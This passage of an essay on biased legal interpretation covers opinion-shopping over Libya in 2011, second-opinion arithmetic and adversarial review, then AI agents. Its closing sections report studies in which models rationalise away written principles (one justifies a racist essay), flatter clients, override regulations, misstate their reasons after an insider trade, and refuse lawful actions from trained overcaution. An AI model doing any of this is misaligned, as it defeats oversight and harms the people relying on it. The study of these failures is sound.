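The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to withdraw American forces from "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress has authorised them to stay. Obama ordered air strikes in March 2011 as part of an international campaign against Muammar Gaddafi's forces, and the 60 days ran out on May 20 without authorisation from Congress. NATO had taken over the campaign by then, but American aircraft were still refuelling allied planes and attacking air defences, and American drones were still firing missiles.

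That June, Charlie Savage reported in *The New York Times* that Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, and Caroline Krass, acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, had told the White House that these operations were hostilities. The White House counsel, Robert Bauer, and the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, disagreed. Normally the Office of Legal Counsel would have collected the other lawyers' views and then settled the question. This time the White House collected the views itself, and Obama adopted Bauer and Koh's.

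Koh defended the decision before a Senate committee. He said that the Resolution does not define "hostilities" and that government lawyers had told Congress in 1975 that the word meant forces actively exchanging fire with an enemy. He argued that the Libya mission was limited, no American ground troops were at risk, escalation was unlikely and the United States was using modest force. He did not claim that the president could disregard the Resolution. The White House added that disagreement about how an old statute applied to a new kind of conflict was ordinary and healthy.

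This is a serious defence. Obama, not his lawyers, was responsible for executing the law, and Bauer and Koh were senior officials whose jobs included advising on such questions. Koh had also spent much of his academic career criticising presidents for exceeding their war powers, so he was not an obvious choice for someone who wanted a compliant lawyer. But the House committee that drafted the Resolution had preferred "hostilities" to "armed conflict" because it thought the word broader. Ten members of Congress sued, but a judge dismissed the case for lack of standing, so no court ruled on what "hostilities" meant.

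Obama may have wanted a lawyer who would say yes, or he may have listened to four lawyers and found two of them more convincing. Outsiders cannot tell which, and given experiments on the bias blind spot, he might not have known himself. The procedure was weak in either case, because he needed only one favourable view to proceed and the public learned about the unfavourable ones from a newspaper.

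### The arithmetic of asking again

Suppose an adviser approves an unsound reading with probability 0.2. If the beneficiary has to accept the first adviser's answer, one unsound reading in five gets through. If the beneficiary can ask five independent advisers and needs only one approval, all five refuse with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the reading gets through with probability 0.67. The beneficiary will therefore usually find an adviser who approves the unsound reading, even if every adviser is honest and fairly reliable.

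| Rule | Chance that an unsound reading passes |
|---|---|
| One adviser, named in advance | 0.20 |
| Any one of five | 0.67 |
| At least three of five | 0.06 |
| All five | 0.0003 |

Shopping for opinions also makes a favourable one less informative to everyone else. Suppose that half of all proposed readings are sound, and that each adviser independently approves a sound reading with probability 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.2. If one adviser named in advance approves a reading, the chance that it is sound rises from 50% to 82%. If an outsider knows only that at least one of five advisers approved, the chance is 60%. The opinion letter looks the same in both cases, so the outsider needs to know how many advisers the beneficiary asked.

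### Two readers who make the same mistakes

Shopping for a favorable legal opinion is harder when advisers think alike, because asking five who always agree is no better than asking one. But when a rule requires two advisers to agree, that similarity makes the second opinion less useful.

Let *p* be the probability that a reader accepts an unsound reading, and assume that it is the same for both readers. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the readers always make the same ones. For two yes-or-no events with equal probabilities, correlation is the probability that both happen, minus *p*², divided by *p*(1−*p*). Rearranging this gives:

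P(both err) = *p*² + *r*·*p*(1−*p*)

At *p* = 0.3, a single reader accepts 30% of unsound readings. Adding a second reader whose errors are unrelated to the first's reduces this to 9%. If the correlation between their errors is *r* = 0.5, both readers accept 19.5% of unsound readings (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195). The second reader then repeats 65% of the first reader's errors and catches only 35%, compared with 70% when the errors are unrelated.

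A less skilled reader can therefore be the better choice. One who accepts 40% of unsound readings, but whose errors are independent of the first reader's, lowers the joint error to 0.12. She might also block more sound readings, which is a drawback of any second-opinion requirement. Two independent readers who each accept 90% of sound readings will together pass only 81%.

These numbers are illustrative. Measuring *r* for real lawyers would be difficult because people often dispute which reading was right. The causes of correlated error (two readers tending to be wrong on the same questions) are easier to identify. Two readers may have the same training or employer, work from the same incomplete facts, or answer the same slanted question, and the second may see the first one's conclusion before forming her own. A Senate subcommittee found in 2005 that the accounting firm KPMG had sent buyers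 of its tax shelters to a law firm for a second, supposedly independent opinion, although the two firms had collaborated on the drafts. The same concern applies when one AI model checks another.

### Choosing and binding the second reader

A second-opinion requirement should name the reviewer before the legal question arises, make the party that benefits disclose every opinion it sought, and block the action or deny it legal protection until the reviewer agrees. The tax defence, the double lock and the Libya decision meet these conditions to different degrees.

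| | US tax defence | UK warrants | Libya, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the second reader | The taxpayer, though the law excludes some advisers | The commissioner's office | The president |
| Who learns of a refusal | A court, if the case gets that far | The minister, with reasons; the public sees totals | The public, through a newspaper |
| What happens without agreement | The taxpayer may owe a penalty if she is wrong | No warrant, except briefly in urgent cases | Nothing |

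Naming the person who will give the second opinion in advance helps only if the beneficiary has not picked someone sympathetic. Britain's prime minister appoints the Judicial Commissioners, but on the recommendation of a group that includes the country's most senior judges.

Requiring people to disclose earlier opinions, like publishing government opinions, could discourage them from asking for advice. Limiting the duty to opinions on a definite proposal, disclosed only to the second reader, would reduce this problem. If three others had already refused to approve the proposal, she would know that and their reasons, although she should probably form her own view before reading theirs.

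The usual argument against requiring agreement is that it causes delay, which matters most in an emergency. Libya was not an emergency in this sense, because the White House knew from the first week when the 60 days would end, and a named reader would have had ample time to answer. The constitutional objection is harder to answer, since many presidents would deny that a subordinate can veto their reading of the law. Congress could avoid part of that dispute by using a milder form of the requirement, which would protect officials from later liability only if the named reader had agreed.

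The second reader also depends on what the first tells her. A commissioner reviewing a warrant works mainly from the agency's own application, and nobody has the job of arguing for refusal. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to show IPCO certain documents, and released them only in September 2024, after the commissioner challenged the refusal. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) concerns a case in which MI5 officers breached their duties of candour and disclosure.

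## Adversarial review

In adversarial review, a proposer wants to act on a reading of the law, an opponent argues against that reading, and a separate decider rules. The decider therefore hears an argument against the proposal, which a British judge reviewing a surveillance warrant does not. An ordinary lawsuit works this way, but there the opponent turns up because she has something to lose. If she is absent or does not know the question has come up, someone has to appoint an opponent for her. From 1587, the Catholic Church appointed an official, popularly called the devil's advocate, to argue against candidates for sainthood.

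A second reader has to be neutral because people rely on that reader's conclusion, but an opponent does not, because everyone knows the opponent's conclusion in advance. If Safeco had hired a lawyer to argue for its customers, she would have claimed that a first premium can be an "increase" whatever she privately thought, so the company could have learned only from her reasons. On Kunda's account, a motivated reader searches only part of the available evidence. An opponent with the opposite motive will search the rest.

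### One presenter or two

In 1958 the legal philosopher Lon Fuller helped write a report for American lawyers and law teachers that defended adversarial argument as a remedy for hasty judgment. It argued that a judge working alone soon fits a new case to a familiar pattern and then stops looking. John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested this idea in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972).

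Participants in the experiment judged whether a man accused of assault had acted lawfully. Some first read a series of similar cases in which the accused was plainly in the wrong, which led them to expect guilt. All participants then heard evidence for both sides, either from a single presenter or from two presenters who each took one side. The earlier cases swayed judgments less when there were two presenters. The same researchers repeated the experiment in 1976 with American and French participants and again found that two presenters reduced the bias.

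Critics objected that the single presenter was a poor model of non-adversarial European trials, where the judge studies the file and questions witnesses herself. That weakens the experiment as a comparison of legal systems, but it matters less here because an official who approves a legal memo often hears from only one presenter. A more serious limit is that the participants' bias was only an expectation the experimenters had just created, and no participant gained anything from a guilty verdict.

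Opposed presenters can also distort what the decider hears. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) reports an experiment in which participants played lawyers gathering facts, and the researchers controlled how many of those facts were favourable. Participants who represented a client with a weak case searched harder than neutral investigators did, which made the case look more even than it was. In two later experiments, students watched a film of a fight and then spoke to either a partisan or a neutral lawyer. When they testified a week later, those who had spoken to a partisan leaned towards that lawyer's client. Biased testimony is a smaller problem for questions of law, because an interview cannot change the text of a statute.

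### Assigned dissent and real dissent

An appointed opponent may not believe what she argues. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this matters. In their first experiment, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive. The experimenters wrote all the arguments that seemed to come from other group members. Two of these members shared the participant's preference for a low sum. In some groups a third argued for a high one, and participants believed either that he meant it or that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in both cases. Participants who thought he was playing a role mostly thought of more points supporting their own position.

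Participants in that experiment did not know the role-player's real opinion, which might have explained the result. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore added groups in which participants knew whether he agreed with what he was arguing. They also measured the number and quality of the solutions participants proposed. Real dissenters did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate, including one known to believe his assigned position. Nemeth explained in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

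Nemeth's experiments are a warning for companies that ask a junior lawyer to "play the other side" for an afternoon, but they are weaker evidence about courts. The participants were defending a position they had already taken, while a judge may not have formed one, and judges are used to lawyers who argue for a living. The experiments also didn't measure whether anyone reached a correct answer. Simon argues that playing an adversarial role pulls people's beliefs towards the side they argue, so assigned lawyers may also become more sincere as they work.

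*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared two ways of organising role-played dissent, using 25 groups with a complicated planning task. Some groups had a devil's advocate to attack the plan, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which someone develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. Every group had some form of dissent, so we can't tell from this comparison how much better either method is than none. Where there is a choice, the safest course is to appoint someone who already disagrees with the proposed reading and let her argue for the one she prefers.

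### Outside lawyers at the surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves secret surveillance in the United States, and for most of its history it heard only from the government. From 2006 it let the National Security Agency collect records of most Americans' telephone calls under a statute that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. After Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders in 2013, civil liberties groups sued, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court held that "relevant" did not cover collection on that scale. But a trial judge had also heard both sides and agreed with the government, so hearing an opposing argument did not make the answer obvious.

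The next month Congress required the surveillance court to appoint an outside lawyer or expert, called an amicus curiae ("friend of the court"), for novel or significant questions of law, unless the judge finds that this would not be appropriate. The rules are in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Judges choose the amicus from a list of at least five people with security clearance, kept by the presiding judges of the surveillance court and its appeal court. The amicus may argue for Americans' privacy or just explain a technology, so she does not always oppose the government. She sees whatever the judge considers relevant, although national security can limit her access to classified papers and the government may withhold privileged ones.

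The judge thus decides whether a question is novel before anyone has argued that it is. This is a weakness because a one-sided presentation can make a hard question look easy. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021), a study of the first five years, called the record "mixed at best" and found several apparently novel cases in which the court had appointed no amicus.

Congress partly fixed this in April 2024 by requiring the court to appoint an amicus for each yearly review under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, unless the court finds that this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. Section 702 lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies, under certifications that the court reviews each year. Under the 2024 law, every amicus may address only the issues the court identifies, and the court should prefer people with experience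 of both privacy and intelligence collection for the yearly reviews. Goitein (2026), in testimony to Congress, criticised both of these changes and argued that the second favours former government staff. People without a government background will find it hard to show experience of intelligence collection, but an amicus who has never seen a surveillance programme from the inside may not know what to ask.

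Another change requires the presiding judge to name lawyers to review ordinary applications to watch a particular American. The lawyers give a written account of any weaknesses and recommend approval, denial or changes. Because they may recommend approval, they are closer to second readers than to opponents.

#### What the appointments have achieved

In 2024 the court and its appeal court appointed five people a total of seven times and never found an appointment inappropriate, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. That year the court received 308 proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. It modified 21% of them, denied 5% in part and denied none in full. In 2025 it received 257, modified 32%, denied 6% in part and denied three in full, according to a letter from the Department of Justice (2026). The new reviewing lawyers may have contributed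 to the increase, but this can't be determined from the totals because they don't separate applications about Americans from the rest.

Individual decisions are more informative. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American spy agencies, publishes redacted versions of some of the court's opinions. ODNI reports that in July 2024 the court appointed amici four days after the government submitted procedures under the new law. When it reviewed the 2025 certifications, the court asked amici how the government's reading of the statute in a separate request, about drug trafficking, would affect its procedures (ODNI 2025). The court approved those certifications in March. It refused the drug-trafficking request on February 20 and approved an amended version on April 9 (ODNI 2026).

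The best evidence that an amicus changed a result comes from a critic of that result, the Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026). The post supports the surveillance programme and discusses its use to vet foreigners who want to enter the United States. An amicus warned the court that vetting could reveal the identities of Americans, and limits on disclosure followed. The post suggests that these limits may be "overkill". Even if they are, the amicus had raised a risk that the government had little reason to emphasise.

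The yearly appointments now depend on Congress. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, and as of November 18 Congress had not decided whether to restore it through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Collection continues under an existing certification. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* notes that, according to lawmakers and aides, the court approved it in March. Unless Congress acts, an amicus will have no new certification to examine. The separate rule for novel questions does not depend on Section 702.

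### Special advocates in British closed hearings

Britain gives the absent party a lawyer with a clearer duty to oppose. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that people facing deportation on security grounds needed a better way to challenge secret evidence. Parliament created these lawyers, called special advocates, the following year, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 extended their use to ordinary civil claims, such as those over alleged British involvement in torture.

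A special advocate is a barrister with security clearance who represents the interests of someone the court has shut out of part of a hearing. She can talk freely to him until she reads the secret material. After that, she needs the court's permission to discuss the case with him, and the government learns of her request. She may read that he met a suspect on a certain day but be unable to ask him where he was. Lord Bingham, then the senior law lord, compared such advocates to people "taking blind shots at a hidden target".

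| | US surveillance-court amicus | UK special advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The court, usually from a list its presiding judges keep | A government law officer, usually following the excluded person's choice |
| Task | The issues the court identifies | The interests of the excluded person |
| Access to evidence | What the court finds relevant, within security limits | The secret material the government relies on, and material that hurts its case |
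| Contact with the affected person | None, since the person does not know | Free at first, then only with the court's permission |

The House of Lords reduced the problem in 2009 by ruling on control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts. It held that the government must tell people under these orders enough about the allegations for them to give their advocate useful instructions. The government can still keep the details secret, but it may have to drop any allegation it will not outline.

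Special advocates have won cases despite these limits. In 2004 a tribunal ruled against the detention of a Libyan known as M after special advocates challenged the secret evidence, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision. Two years later, one special advocate happened to act in two Algerian cases and noticed that the government had made contradictory claims about the same false passport. Neither suspect could have found the contradiction, because neither had seen both files. Using a small group of advocates repeatedly therefore has a benefit that would be lost if each case had a new lawyer.

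### When the opposition is too weak

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* names ten people, including partners in law firms and technology executives. Most of them have other full-time jobs, while the government lawyers they face work on surveillance all year. The court normally has to rule within 60 days in a Section 702 review. In Britain, Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge who reviewed the 2013 Act, recommended more support for special advocates.

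Unequal resources can bias adversarial review. Suppose there are five good arguments for a doubtful reading and five against it. A well-staffed proposer finds 90% of the arguments for it, and an overworked opponent finds 40% of those against. On average the decider hears 4.5 arguments for the reading and two against, so if she counts them, an even question seems to favour the proposer by more than two to one. She could correct for this by dividing each count by the share of arguments that side found (4.5 ÷ 0.9 and 2 ÷ 0.4 both equal 5), but she rarely knows those shares.

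The proposer can also weaken the opposition by choosing it. A company's chief lawyer who picks a colleague to argue against her will probably not pick the most stubborn one, and the colleague will still work for her afterwards. British practice reduces this risk by letting the excluded person choose, although a government law officer makes the appointment. In America the judges choose, which protects the amicus from the agencies but not from politics. When they added Jennifer Daskal to the list in 2026, Republican lawmakers called the choice "insane" because of her past links to a disinformation board under President Joe Biden, Fox News reports. They objected that she was partisan, but that is a much weaker reason to reject someone whose job is to argue than it would be to reject a judge.

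An opponent who sees only the proposer's facts can attack the reasoning but miss a false premise. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. A lawyer who had only those applications would have caught few of these problems. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which press reports revealed that agencies had used filters to find Americans' messages without logging these searches as queries, so auditors could not review them. Laperruque campaigns against warrantless surveillance and the ruling that criticised it is secret, but the Justice Department has since accepted that using the filter counts as a separate query.

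In the British case of Agent X, MI5 told several courts that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying that a man was its agent. The statement was exposed as false because a BBC reporter had his own record of calls in which an MI5 officer had confirmed that the man was an agent. An opponent therefore needs some source of facts that the proposer does not control, such as direct access to the agency's systems or the right to question its staff.

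Adversarial review doesn't help if the person deciding shares the proposer's stake. Unlike most appointed opponents, the lawyers who disagreed over Libya in 2011 were real dissenters with access to the facts. But Barack Obama, who chose between their views, also wanted to continue the campaign. A company has the same problem when its chief executive decides a question about the company's profits after hearing both sides.

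### Making use of two biased arguments

The opponent is biased too. The two sides' biases sometimes nearly cancel out. In Moore's experiment on valuing a company, the midpoint between the average valuations of the sellers' agents and the buyers' agents was $13.7 million, close to the professors' $14 million. But a decider who always split the difference would reward whichever side exaggerated more, and most legal questions, such as whether a first premium can be an "increase", have no midpoint.

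A neutral investigator works better than two opposing advocates in some settings, but *Advocates* (1999), by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, identifies a drawback. If an investigator's reward depends on whether her evidence changes the decision, she has little reason to search on both sides, because what she finds on one may cancel what she finds on the other. Two advocates do not have this problem, since each gains from her own discoveries.

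Opponents' arguments help only if the decider can check them. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition between informed parties with opposed interests can lead even an unsophisticated decider to the right answer, if the parties can hide facts but cannot lie about them. Legal argument often comes close to this condition because most of its sources are public. When opponents of the 2026 records opinion raised the Property Clause, Judge Bates could read the clause himself instead of trusting them. He could not have checked a claim about a secret intelligence source the same way. Proposals to have AI models debate each other before a judge also depend on whether the judge can check the models' claims.

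The decider must also notice what neither side has mentioned. Both sides may have a reason to avoid a point. For example, both may prefer a broad ruling to a narrow one that would settle the case. The decider needs the power to ask her own questions and demand more evidence, and she needs to know the subject well enough to know what to ask. Participants in the 1972 experiment could only listen, which is another reason to be careful with its results.

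Finally, she must be free and willing to reject the proposal. If she would lose her job for refusing, a better opponent will only make her more uncomfortable. Requiring her to write down the opponent's best argument and why it failed would at least let a later reader judge whether she took it seriously.

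## Whether an AI agent can be an interested interpreter

An AI agent can be asked to interpret the law while working for a company that may benefit from the interpretation. Unlike the interpreters in the earlier cases, it has no salary, friends or reputation to protect, so a company might still hope for a disinterested reading. But if Safeco had put an agent in charge of pricing new policies and sending out notices, the agent would have been working for Safeco when it decided whether a first premium can be an "increase", and it would have had to decide that before it dealt with its first customer.

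### Agents that refuse illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue that some agents should have to apply the law to their own conduct. At least in high-stakes settings such as government, they think the law should require agents that refuse illegal orders and illegal means, even when the principal (the person or body on whose behalf the agent acts) wants them. They contrast this law-following AI with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit, obeys the law only when breaking it would do its principal more harm than good.

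Earlier scholars often assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can already reason about ordinary statutes with some reliability. They leave open which laws an agent should follow, and they would let it take some legal risks.

A law-following AI agent has to stop a task if it concludes that the task is illegal, so anything that pushes it towards finishing the task also pushes it towards reading the law as allowing the task. A lawyer who would never break the law for a client, but who spends her days looking for ways in which the law permits what the client wants, is in much the same position. An AI henchman has no need to misread the law, because it can conclude that an order is illegal and carry it out anyway.

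O'Keefe and colleagues list among their open questions how to tell whether an AI agent is making "a good faith effort to follow a ..." or merely rationalising. They consider having the agent predict what a court would decide, and they expect agents to consult human lawyers in some cases. They also worry that law-following agents will have strong incentives to find loopholes that legislators would have closed if they had known about them.

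### Four sources of a stake

An agent's reading could lean towards one answer for at least four reasons.

The first is behaviour that the agent's developer rewarded in training. Developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If finished tasks scored well, the model may still tend to finish tasks, whoever it later works for. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), which introduces a test for groups of agents, argues that current evaluations reward agents for completing a task whether or not they followed the rules.

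The task itself can have a similar effect without special training. An agent told to issue 10,000 policies by Friday will finish sooner if none of them needs a notice.

Loyalty to the user is a separate source of bias. Users often reveal their view of the law, and a model may tend to agree with it, which researchers call sycophancy. An agent could also be loyal without agreeing with the user, by choosing whatever reading saves the user money.

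Finally, the company that built the model has its own commercial and legal interests. It might gain if its agents read copyright or privacy law narrowly. These interests could also make an agent too cautious. O'Keefe and colleagues note that AI companies already train their systems to avoid actions that could expose the companies or their customers to liability. An agent with that training might treat a lawful action as forbidden.

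| Source of the stake | Who gains | What an experiment would vary |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rewarded in training | Possibly nobody | Which behaviour the training rewards |
| The task in hand | Usually whoever set the task | Which reading lets the agent finish |
| Loyalty to the user | The user | Which side the user is on |
| The developer's position | The company that built the model | Whether the dispute involves that company or a rival |

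The experiments described below concern training, tasks and users. None of them tests whether a model favours its own developer when it interprets the law.

### Interest without feelings

We can define an agent's interest by its effect on the agent's readings. An agent has an interest in an answer if it reads the same legal materials differently when only the beneficiary changes, and the difference favours the beneficiary. This is the logic of the experiments that assigned people to sides at random, and it requires no claim about what the agent feels or wants. As a formula:

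Gap = P(reading, when the agent serves the party it helps) − P(same reading, when the agent serves the party it hurts)

Suppose a researcher runs an agent 100 times on behalf of an insurer and 100 times on behalf of a customer, asking each time whether a first premium can be an "increase". If the agent says no in 70 of the insurer's runs and 30 of the customer's, the gap is 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The researcher has to ask for the agent's own view of the law, because asking for the client's best argument would only measure how well the agent follows instructions. As with people, the gap does not show which reading is right.

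O'Keefe and colleagues treat legal ideas such as intent similarly. They describe an intention as largely a disposition to act in ways that further some end. They add that lawmakers can choose whichever approach best protects life, liberty and the rule of law, without settling whether a machine really has mental states.

One objection is that calling an AI agent "interested" stretches the word. A petrol pump that gives short measure benefits the filling station, but nobody thinks the pump has an interest in the sale. Interests ordinarily belong to beings whose lives can go better or worse, and the definition does not show that a model is one of them. Calling an agent "interested" might also encourage people to blame the agent instead of the company that deployed it.

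A faulty pump, however, gives short measure no matter who owns it, unlike an agent whose reading changes sides when its principal changes. The flat-fee agents in Moore's experiment also showed that an interpreter can be interested without gaining anything herself. A rule that separates the interpreter from the beneficiary addresses bias in the interpretation, whatever its cause.

The objection is stronger for behaviour that comes from training, because there may be no beneficiary. A model that learned in training to recommend delayed payments is not protecting anyone. In that case, "interest" just means a tendency to reach one conclusion. As for blame, O'Keefe and colleagues hold that giving agents legal duties should not relieve developers and users of theirs.

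### A model that explained away its instructions

Training is the source with the most direct evidence. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small 2024 Meta model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, towards one behaviour and then gave it written rules that required the opposite.

Howe and Carroll ran the experiment in five settings. In one, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In each of the other four, the model had to choose between recommending a safe option and a risky one, or between an immediate payoff and a larger delayed one, and they rewarded one of the two choices. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer. It produced 16 answers to each question, and the training method used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. They repeated this for ten rounds.

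Howe and Carroll then tested the model on new questions and added a list of principles, which they called a constitution. For example, a model that had learned to recommend the immediate payoff was given principles that favoured the delayed one. As training progressed, the model followed the constitution less often, and its reasoning increasingly misread the principles or played them down. In one case, it justified writing a racist essay by arguing that the essay would anger people, raise awareness and so help to combat racism. The pattern appeared whether training favoured caution and the constitution favoured risk, or the reverse.

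A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning on a scale from 1 (genuine) to 5 (motivated). To check these scores, one of the two researchers rated 50 examples. The ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. The agreement is good, but all 50 examples came from one setting and one round of training, and the rater was not independent of the study.

Howe and Carroll also asked a small model to judge whether answers complied with the constitution. Over the course of training, it approved more and more violations when it saw the reasoning along with the answer, though it caught those same violations when it saw only the answer. The reasoning almost never persuaded a stronger reviewer.

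The constitution served here much like a statute, and the model treated it much as Kunda's motivated reasoners treat evidence. Worryingly, though, Howe and Carroll's model broke principles that left it little room for argument, whereas Kunda's reasoners needed a presentable justification. Clear drafting may therefore restrain a trained model less than it restrains a lawyer.

But the experiment differs in several ways from an agent reading law. The model was much weaker than current agents, the tasks were artificial, and the researchers deliberately created the conflict by rewarding behaviour that the constitution ruled out. In the four settings with a choice of options, the prompt also asked the model to say which answer it thought was right before it worked through the principles, which encourages it to defend a choice it has already made. When Howe and Carroll simply told the model to follow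 the constitution, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily.

### Taking the client's side

A model can also adopt the bias of the person it is advising. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on legal consultations based on 461 real court cases, 264 Chinese and 197 American. Legal experts wrote two versions of each case. One gave the facts as the client believed them, in everyday language, and the other gave the facts and reasoning in the court's record. The model being tested could question a simulated client, who answered from the first version, for up to ten turns. It then had to write a legal memo, which a panel of other models marked against both versions. On a sample of 422 items, legal experts agreed with the panel 95.5% of the time.

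The best model, GPT-5.5, covered 84% of the relevant facts but carried only 58% into its memo in a form consistent with the court's record. Zhang and colleagues regard such a large gap as a sign of "legal sycophancy", in which a model accepts the client's story as its premise and uses its legal knowledge to support it. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts, and the conversation supported every claim it made. But it built its memo on the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages, without first checking whether any contract or policy promised the bonus.

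This looks like a lawyer who has adopted her client's view, but the gap is only indirect evidence, because a model that was bad at legal reasoning would show it too. The models also did worse with deferential or withdrawn clients than with clients who challenged them. Much of that loss was in gathering information, which suggests some failures came from asking too few questions rather than from giving in to pressure. A more revealing test would give a model the same dispute twice, once with each party as the client, and compare the memos.

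Cho and colleagues came closer to this design. They had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, summarise 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The models wrote as a judge, a prosecutor, a lawyer for one side, or with no role. Three people with Swiss legal training checked the summaries of ten cases. In the criminal cases, they judged all of o1's defence-lawyer summaries favourable to the defence, compared with less than 20% of its prosecutor summaries.

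The automatic scores for all 200 cases show a much smaller effect. Cho and colleagues scored each summary by subtracting the share of unfavourable facts it included from the share of favourable ones. Defence-lawyer summaries scored 0.01 or 0.04, depending on the classifying model, while summaries with no role scored about 0.05. Across different versions of the test, the scores varied by at least as much as their own size. It is clearer that summaries written for lawyers left out more facts overall.

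Part of the shift also came from the models following instructions, since the prompts told those playing lawyers to present arguments for their clients and those playing judges to be impartial. Writing a one-sided brief on request doesn't mean that the writer has misread the law. Spamann's students argued for a side and then gave their honest forecast, but Cho and colleagues did not ask the models for an equivalent forecast. Their study shows that a model can write from one side, but it doesn't show that doing so changes the model's estimate of who is right.

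They also warn that models may begin to infer a user's role from earlier conversations, even when nobody states it. If so, a company's agent would not need instructions to favour the company, because its working files would show whom it works for.

### Agents with a rule to follow

Several recent studies have tested how AI agents behave under a legal rule. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and told them to keep costs down. An environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000. The cheapest vendor with the relevant environmental certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800.

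In the basic trials, the models chose a certified vendor between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. These figures understate how often the agents followed the rules, because one of the three wordings said that certification was not mandatory, so an agent that bought from a cheaper vendor in those trials broke no rule. When the prompt said that the law "requires" certified vendors and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models chose one every time. Adding a small and unlikely fine cut Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 100% to 34%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a known effect in people, who may treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule.

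Okamoto and colleagues found that two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, complied far less when the rule's verb changed from "expects" to "recommends". They conclude that some models read advisory verbs as optional. A careful lawyer might agree, since a recommendation does not usually create a duty. But the lenient reading was always cheaper in this experiment, so we cannot tell whether the saving influenced how the models read the verb.

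The agents mentioned the regulation in 96% of 6,743 violations, usually acknowledging it and then overriding it. That is closer to a henchman knowingly breaking a rule than to an interpreter reading it with bias, although the study had no separate category for agents that argued the rule did not apply.

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) compared 11 models with 176 people on commercial design tasks. Each had to choose images from a pool of 200, half in the public domain and half under copyright. The images looked alike, and only the information attached to each file showed its copyright status. With no mention of copyright, the models chose a protected image in about 38% to 50% of runs, and people did so in about 36%. An agent that chose without checking would pick a protected image about half the time, so these rates suggest carelessness more than any inclination to infringe.

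Hui and colleagues also read 100 of the violations. In about 45%, the agent never opened the copyright information. In about a quarter, it opened the information and chose the image anyway, and some of these agents reasoned that the user must already have secured the rights because the file was in the project folder. That assumption comes closer to motivated reasoning, because it conveniently let the agent finish the job. But it was about whether a licence existed, not about what copyright law means, and Hui and colleagues excluded cases where fair use was a plausible defence.

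*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) measures whether agents break European Union law when carrying out ordinary requests, but it examines single steps and likewise scores conduct. No known published test requires an agent to interpret a doubtful rule that binds its own actions while varying who benefits. Such a test would be fairly easy to build. A researcher could take the dispute over "increase", let some agents finish their task only if notices are unnecessary and others only if notices are required, and record each agent's reading before it acts.

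### Whether a model can be sincere

Nobody knows whether a model can believe it is being fair, as a sincere person does, but we can observe one aspect of sincerity. A lawyer is insincere if she presents a reading as right when she thinks it is wrong, and an agent can do something similar. Okamoto and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure from its manager, made an illegal insider trade and then concealed its reasons when it reported back. The reasons it reported differed from those it had acted on, so it seems fair to call the report insincere.

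An AI agent can be sincere, in the limited sense that its reasoning, its report and its later actions all rest on the same interpretation, and still be biased. Howe and Carroll point out that a model's written reasoning could faithfully record how it reached its answer and still mislead a reader, because the process itself was motivated. This limited sincerity is enough for the comparison with people, whose sincere bias is hard to catch because they too have no hidden second opinion to discover.

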